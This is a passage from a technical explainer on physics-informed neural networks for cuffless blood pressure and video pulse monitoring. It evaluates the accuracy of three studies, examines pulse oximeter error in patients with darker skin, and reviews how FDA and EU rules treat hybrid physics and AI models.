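Engineers can also make the equation one layer of a neural network. Earlier layers might estimate the pulse transit time from a noisy signal, and the final layer might convert that time into a pressure. The output still satisfies the equation, but an error in the estimated time causes an error in the pressure. If the network estimates 190 ms when the true time is 200 ms, the pressure comes out 6 mmHg too high, and the equation does not reveal the mistake.

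A looser method is to penalise the network during training whenever it breaks the equation. Engineers call the result a physics-informed neural network, and *PITN* (2024) applies the idea to cuffless blood pressure. Training minimises

total loss = error against measured values + λ × violation of the equation

The weight λ sets how strongly the equation influences training. At λ = 0 the equation has no effect, and at a very large λ the network fits the equation at the expense of the measurements. The penalty applies only during training, and only to the examples and points the engineers chose. After release, the software does not prevent outputs that violate the equation for an unusual patient.

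A reviewer can tell these designs apart by feeding the software a nonsense signal. If the equation is the whole model or its last layer, the output will be wrong but will still satisfy the equation. A network trained with a penalty for violating the equation may produce output that does not satisfy it.

### A smartwatch trained on the equations of blood flow

Crandall, Schuessler and colleagues (2026) built a watch that estimates blood pressure without an initial cuff reading (*Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models*). The watch passes a weak current through the wrist and measures how the electrical resistance changes with each heartbeat.

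A conventional neural network, the encoder, compresses five heartbeats of signal into 47 numbers. A second network takes those numbers, a position in the wrist artery and a moment in the heartbeat, and returns the pressure and speed of the blood there. During training, the team penalised the second network when its output broke the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, for flow in a tube with elastic walls.

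The models have between 0.38 and 1.02 million parameters. The physics network has six layers of 100 neurons, or about 56,000 parameters, so the encoder accounts for at least 85% of each model's parameters.

The equations contain only differences in pressure between neighbouring points, so a prediction that is 20 mmHg too high throughout the artery satisfies them as well as the correct one. The absolute level, which a doctor needs, comes mainly from the measured pressures in the training data. Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that they could not write the link between the resistance signal and the blood flow into the Navier-Stokes equations, so the network learns it from examples.

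The team recorded 75 healthy volunteers, including after exercise, and 86 patients with hypertension, cardiovascular disease or other conditions. The reference readings came from finger-worn monitors, not arterial lines. For the patients, the mean absolute error was 7.3 mmHg systolic and 3.9 mmHg diastolic. The systolic limits of agreement ran from −22 to +21 mmHg, which implies an SD of about 11 mmHg, above the 8 mmHg that ISO 81060-2 allows.

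Even these figures are too favorable. For nearly every participant, the team trained on about 90% of that person's data and tested on the rest. The main results exclude the ten people whom the team kept out of training entirely. Six of those ten were patients chosen at random from the half whose signals a simple linear model fitted best. The team also removed the most unusual 5% of blood pressure curves from the test data, which the finished watch could not do because it would not have the reference pressure. Crandall and colleagues say they did not intend the study as a formal validation.

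### A bed that senses the heartbeat

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Deep Learning Model for Contactless Blood Pressure Monitoring from Triaxial Bodyseismography*, fixed three vibration sensors under the frame of a hospital bed. Each heartbeat shakes the body slightly, and the sensors record the shaking in three directions. The team treats the body and the bed as a set of weights on springs:

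z″ + D z′ + Ω² z = F

Here z describes the movement, D the damping, Ω the natural frequencies and F the push from the heart. Each signal passes through its own encoder. A layer in the middle of the network projects the encoders' outputs into hidden states, and training penalises those states when they don't follow the equation over time. The constraint is a training penalty like the watch's, although the team calls this a physics-constrained layer.

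The evaluation was much stricter than the watch's. The team collected 162 hours of recordings from 21 patients with arterial lines and held out each patient in turn, so every test patient was new to the model. With recalibration about every eight hours, the mean absolute error for systolic pressure was 6.0 mmHg, with an SD of 7.8 mmHg. With a single calibration at the start, the error was 9.3 mmHg, and without any calibration it was 15.5 mmHg, with an SD of 20 mmHg. The quality filter accepted only 38% of the ten-second segments, although about three-quarters of the recorded minutes contained at least one accepted segment.

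### Pulse rate from video of a face

A camera can pick up the tiny changes in skin colour that accompany each heartbeat. *PHASE-Net* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that turns such video into a pulse signal with 0.29 million parameters, fewer than any of the seven networks it was compared with. The paper simplifies the Navier-Stokes equations to the equation of a damped oscillator, shows that the oscillator's position is a weighted sum of past inputs, and chooses a type of network that computes such sums.

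The derivation supports the network less than it seems to, because any linear system with fixed coefficients that responds only to its past inputs has a solution of this form. The same reasoning would justify using the same network to model the temperature of a heated room. The trained weights also do not have to correspond to any oscillator.

When the network was trained and tested on videos from the same dataset, its mean errors in heart rate on four public datasets were 0.15, 0.14, 5.9 and 4.8 beats per minute. When it was trained on three of the datasets and tested on the fourth, the errors were 10.0, 2.9, 2.6 and 10.3. It beat the other trained networks in all four of these tests. But in the first test, two older hand-designed formulas had lower errors, 7.2 and 7.4, although their readings correlated less well with the true rate.

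| | Smartwatch | Bed sensors | Face video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Blood pressure | Blood pressure | Pulse rate |
| Parameters | 0.38 to 1.02 million | More than 1.5 million, judging by the layer sizes | 0.29 million |
| Role of the equation | Training penalty on flow inside the artery | Training penalty on hidden states | Reason for choosing the type of network |
| Test people | Mostly the same as in training | New patients | Same dataset, then a new one |
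| Mean absolute error | 7.3 mmHg systolic in patients | 6.0 mmHg systolic, or 15.5 without calibration | 0.1 to 5.9 beats per minute, then 2.6 to 10.3 |

None of these models is compact, because even 290,000 parameters are too many to examine one by one. Their makers could not use the arguments that apply to a formula with three constants.

### Checking parameters that have units

Engineers can check a constant with a physical meaning against its plausible range, which they cannot do with the weights of an ordinary neural network. If they fit the stiffness of an artery wall and get a value ten times higher than anyone has measured, they know something is wrong before any patient wears the device.

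The check works only if the parameter is identifiable, meaning the data can determine its value. In the transit-time formula, wall stiffness and wall thickness appear only as a product. Doubling one and halving the other gives the same pressure for every patient, so a fit can return an absurd stiffness with a correct pressure, or a sensible stiffness by luck. Engineers can avoid the problem by fitting and reporting the product as one number.

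For the bed model, Zhang and colleagues fitted their spring equation directly to the vibrations and found recurring natural frequencies near 2.9, 7.8 and 34.4 Hz. The network also learns frequencies that have units, but these do not describe the bed, and the team warns against equating them with the measured ones. The network's hidden states have only one value every 0.32 seconds, so they cannot follow vibrations faster than about 1.6 Hz.

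Physical outputs are easier to check than physical parameters. The watch's network predicts blood flow speed as well as blood pressure, which allows a test against ultrasound that would be impossible if it predicted only blood pressure. The team gave it no measured speeds in training. In the healthy volunteers, the peak speed measured by ultrasound fell within the range of the predictions for 76% of people, and within the middle half of the predictions for 38%. The second figure would be about 50% if the predictions had the right spread, so the agreement is only moderate.

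### Testing every input

When a formula has only three inputs, an engineer can divide the range of each into 100 steps and run all one million combinations, including extremes that no study participant would reach. Such a test is impossible for most software. It thoroughly verifies that the software calculates the formula as specified, but it does not show that the formula is right for patients.

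The size of the input limits this test more than the number of parameters does. The smartwatch encoder takes in five heartbeats of 100 samples each. Even if each sample could have only two values, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with 151 digits. A network a hundredth of the size would have just as many possible inputs if it took in the same signal.

A short formula rarely works on the raw signal. The transit-time formula takes a transit time as input, so other software must first find the pulse in a recording full of movement noise. If that software is a neural network, the engineers have tested the formula exhaustively but the harder step of finding the pulse only by sampling. They should therefore apply their disturbances to the raw signal and measure the error in the final output, as they would for a large network.

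### Failures that the equation shows and failures it hides

A clinician who reads a short equation can list conditions in which it will fail, which helps with the failure table. But the list can only cover what the equation contains. Model-form error arises because the equation itself omits or misstates something, so fitting its parameters cannot remove it.

Mean blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and on the resistance of the small vessels. In the bed model, the shaking of the bed carries information about the pumping, but the spring equation leaves out resistance. Zhang and colleagues could measure the effect of this omission because a separate monitor recorded how much blood each patient's heart pumped. Without that monitor, a manufacturer could not have explained the errors. Across the 21 patients, the error in mean pressure was larger where resistance varied more,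 with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation fell to 0.59 after the team allowed for variation in the pressure itself, which is used to calculate resistance. Recalibrating every eight hours made the error much smaller, because each new reference reading corrects for changes in resistance since the last one.

Tests on simulated data cannot reveal model-form error, meaning errors in the equations that generated the data. Crandall and colleagues took real blood pressure curves, used their own equations to calculate the resistance signals that a watch should record, and trained and tested a model on those signals. Its mean absolute error was 0.6 mmHg systolic. The comparable model had an error of 8.6 mmHg for the healthy volunteers who wore the real watch. The difference includes the effects of sensor noise and movement as well as everything that the equations leave out.

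The team's sensitivity analysis has the same limit. They ran their equations 1.5 million times to calculate Sobol indices, and a further analysis found that the size of the simulated pulse at the wrist depended most on the position of the electrodes and the radius of the artery. This is useful for designing a watch, but it describes only the simulator, and the encoder that reads the real signal may respond to other things.

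### How much data the equation saves

If an equation rules out impossible answers, a model should need fewer training examples. The bed study supports this. With the physics penalty, the model kept reasonable accuracy when trained on 40% of the data, but accuracy fell sharply without the penalty as the data shrank.

Whether the physics helped, and by how much, depended on its weight λ. With the full data, the systolic error was 8.0 mmHg without physics (λ = 0), rose to 9.4 at λ = 0.5, and fell to 6.0 at λ = 1.5 before rising again. In the same comparison, the physics-informed *PITN*, which uses an optical sensor and an ECG, had an error of 12.8 mmHg, about the same as a network without physics that used the same kinds of signal.

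*A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (Ha, Sanchez Shiromizu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring with eight electrodes and 32 channels. The same senior researcher led the smartwatch project. The ring's neural network, which has 2.1 million parameters and no physics, had a systolic error of 4.2 mmHg in healthy volunteers, compared with 7.2 to 8.6 mmHg for the watch in that study's healthy volunteers. Both teams tested mostly on people whose data had also been used for training. Ha and colleagues suggest that physics may be unnecessary when there are enough channels and a strong enough network. The comparison doesn't show that physics is useless, because the ring measures far more than the watch does.

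The ring study also shows that a simple model is not guaranteed to stay accurate without recalibration. Five volunteers came back after 3 to 12 months and wore the ring again over several days. Over five days without recalibration, the error of a linear regression, the simplest model in the study, rose from 12 to 34 mmHg, while the error of a much larger network rose only from 12 to 13 mmHg. Five people are too few to show whether this difference holds more generally.

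Building a model on a physical equation can reduce the training data it needs, but not the test data. The uncertainty of a detection rate depends on how many events the test contains, whether the model is a three-constant formula or a large network. The people in the test must also represent the patients who will use the device. All 21 patients in the bed study lay on the same type of hospital bed, so the study can't show how a soft mattress at home would affect the results. All the ring models were less accurate on people the team had left out of training, whose blood pressures differed from those in the training data far more than the blood pressures in the usual test data did.

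### The pulse oximeter as a test of the argument

No physics-based monitor has a longer record than the pulse oximeter. Its sensor shines red and infrared light through a finger. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the finger, which absorbs a little more light. At each wavelength, the software divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then it forms the ratio

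R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

Blood that has given up its oxygen absorbs more red light, so R rises as oxygen falls. Textbooks give the conversion as

SpO₂ = 110 − 25R

where SpO₂ is the estimated oxygen saturation in per cent. An R of 0.4 gives 100%, 0.8 gives 90% and 1 gives 85%. Each error of 0.04 in R moves the reading by one point.

The Beer-Lambert law alone does not produce this line, because it ignores how tissue scatters light. With standard absorption values for blood, it gives a saturation of about 75% at R = 1. Makers therefore fit the conversion to data from healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while testers take blood samples. For safety, testers stop lowering the oxygen when blood saturation reaches about 70%, so any lower reading is an extrapolation.

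An engineer can still predict several failures from the equation. If movement dominates both signals, AC/DC becomes similar at the two wavelengths, so R drifts towards 1 and the display towards 85%, whatever the patient's oxygen level. Methaemoglobin, an altered form of haemoglobin that absorbs both kinds of light about equally, has the same effect. Haemoglobin that carries carbon monoxide absorbs red light much as oxygenated haemoglobin does, so a person with carbon monoxide poisoning can have a normal reading. Two wavelengths can separate only two kinds of haemoglobin. The instructions and medical training cover these failures, and a hospital that suspects poisoning sends a blood sample to the laboratory.

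Skin pigment affects oximeter readings in patients, although the equation suggests it should not. Pigment absorbs a constant share of the light, which reduces AC and DC by the same factor, so it should cancel out of R. In 1990, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported larger errors in Black patients in intensive care. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within minutes of each reading. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements in Black patients and 3.6% of those in white patients. In older data from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Patients with a true saturation below 88% usually need oxygen, but a nurse who sees a reading of 94% has no reason to give it.

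Researchers have suggested several causes. One is that a red light source emits a range of wavelengths and pigment absorbs some more than others, so the light reaching the blood does not have the colour that the conversion assumes.

None of the advantages claimed for small physical models exposed this error. A reading of 94% from an R of 0.64 passes any range check, and testing every possible R would not have found the error, since the software calculated the formula correctly. Because the conversion needs so little data, the FDA's 2013 guidance on oximeters accepted studies with as few as ten volunteers, two of them with dark skin. Two people are far too few to measure a difference of a few percentage points between groups.

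A neural network trained on data from the same volunteers would probably have made the same mistake. The equation helps more once someone has found the error, because engineers can investigate why the pigment term fails to cancel and try purer light sources or extra wavelengths.

In January 2025 the FDA responded to a flaw in the oximeter's two-constant model, which had been in use for decades, by proposing much larger and more diverse studies for medical oximeters. Each study would have at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter of them in each of three bands of skin tone on the Monk scale. The FDA also asked makers to compare accuracy between the bands. The proposal was still a draft in late 2026. Meanwhile the agency advises clinicians to treat the reading as an estimate and consider it alongside the patient's symptoms.

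### The credibility framework for computational models

Medical device makers have long used physical simulations, for example to calculate the stress in an implant or the flow of blood through a pump. The FDA's 2023 credibility guidance and the V&V 40 standard behind it address how far the evidence justifies trusting such a model for a particular purpose.

The procedure starts with the purpose, and the evidence follows from it. For a cuffless monitor that would warn of low blood pressure in intensive care, the steps might look like this:

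| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | The decision that the model will inform | Does this patient need treatment for low pressure now? |
| Context of use | What the model does and how much else staff rely on | Estimates pressure between hourly cuff readings |
| Model risk | Influence of the model on the decision, combined with the consequence of a wrong decision | High, because an hour is long and untreated low pressure can be fatal |
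| Verification | Whether the software solves the equations correctly | Halving the time step changes the pressure by less than 0.5 mmHg |
| Validation | Whether the results match reality | Comparison with arterial lines |
| Uncertainty quantification | How errors in the inputs spread to the output | An interval around each estimate |
| Applicability | Whether the validation resembles the context of use | Patients in shock as well as stable ones |

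"Verification" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in a device file, where it means checking that the whole software meets its specification. How rigorous each step must be depends on the model risk. If nurses took cuff readings every five minutes, the same model would have less influence and its maker could justify less testing. The maker proposes the level of rigor for each step and has to defend it to the reviewer.

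The FDA's guidance lists eight kinds of credibility evidence, including bench tests, comparisons with measurements in living subjects, and results for a whole population of patients. Another is "model plausibility", the argument that the equations and assumptions are reasonable. Physics therefore counts as evidence, but it is weak on its own because it includes no comparison with a measurement. For example, the light-absorption argument for oximeters was highly plausible, but it could not establish their accuracy without measurements.

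### Which rules apply to a hybrid

The credibility guidance covers models built from first principles but not standalone data-driven models, which come under the agency's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. A fitted transit-time formula could plausibly come under both, because the draft defines a model broadly.

A network with an equation inside it falls between a standalone network and a model built only from first principles. The most cautious reading is that reviewers could have separate questions about each part. For the smartwatch, the FDA could ask for everything in the AI draft about the encoder, the training data and the test patients. If the maker also claimed that the blood speeds were physically correct, or used simulated signals as evidence, reviewers could ask for verification and validation of the flow equations as well. If the maker dropped those claims and presented the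 physics only as a training method, the equations would need little more than a description. A maker should raise the matter with the agency before designing its studies, because a hybrid could need two sets of evidence where a plain network needs one.

### Whether any regulator accepts less evidence

Neither the FDA nor the European notified bodies have a rule that reduces the evidence required for a model because it is small or based on physics. The closest American precedent suggests that using physics adds a requirement. HeartFlow sells software that reconstructs a patient's coronary arteries from a CT scan and solves the equations of blood flow to estimate how much a narrowing lowers the pressure. The FDA granted its De Novo request in 2014 and wrote a rule for all later devices of the type. Even for a model that solves established equations, the rule requires both clinical data comparing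 the output with an accepted measurement and non-clinical tests of the modelling method.

In Europe, device law requires the same clinical evaluation whatever type of model the software uses. The one real simplification may come from the AI Act, which defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to produce its outputs. Its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. A monitor that applies a formula with constants from the literature would probably fall outside the Act, and its maker would avoid the data and logging duties that start in 2028. The case is less clear if engineers fit the constants to patient recordings, and a trained encoder in front of the formula would almost certainly bring the whole product under the Act.

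A maker can also reduce the evidence it needs through what the device claims and how it works. The FDA's draft for cuffless blood pressure devices has three tests, but a device that needs no calibration of any kind only has to pass the static one. If physics could remove the need for calibration, the maker could skip the month-long study and the change test, in which blood pressure is deliberately raised or lowered. The smartwatch aims to work without calibration. In healthy volunteers, the version that also used personal measurements, such as artery diameter, was more accurate than the version without them, but it might count as calibrated with personal details and so need the change test. The version without them would only have to pass the static test, which allows an SD of 8 mmHg, but its systolic SD was about 11 mmHg in patients, most of whom were already in its training data.
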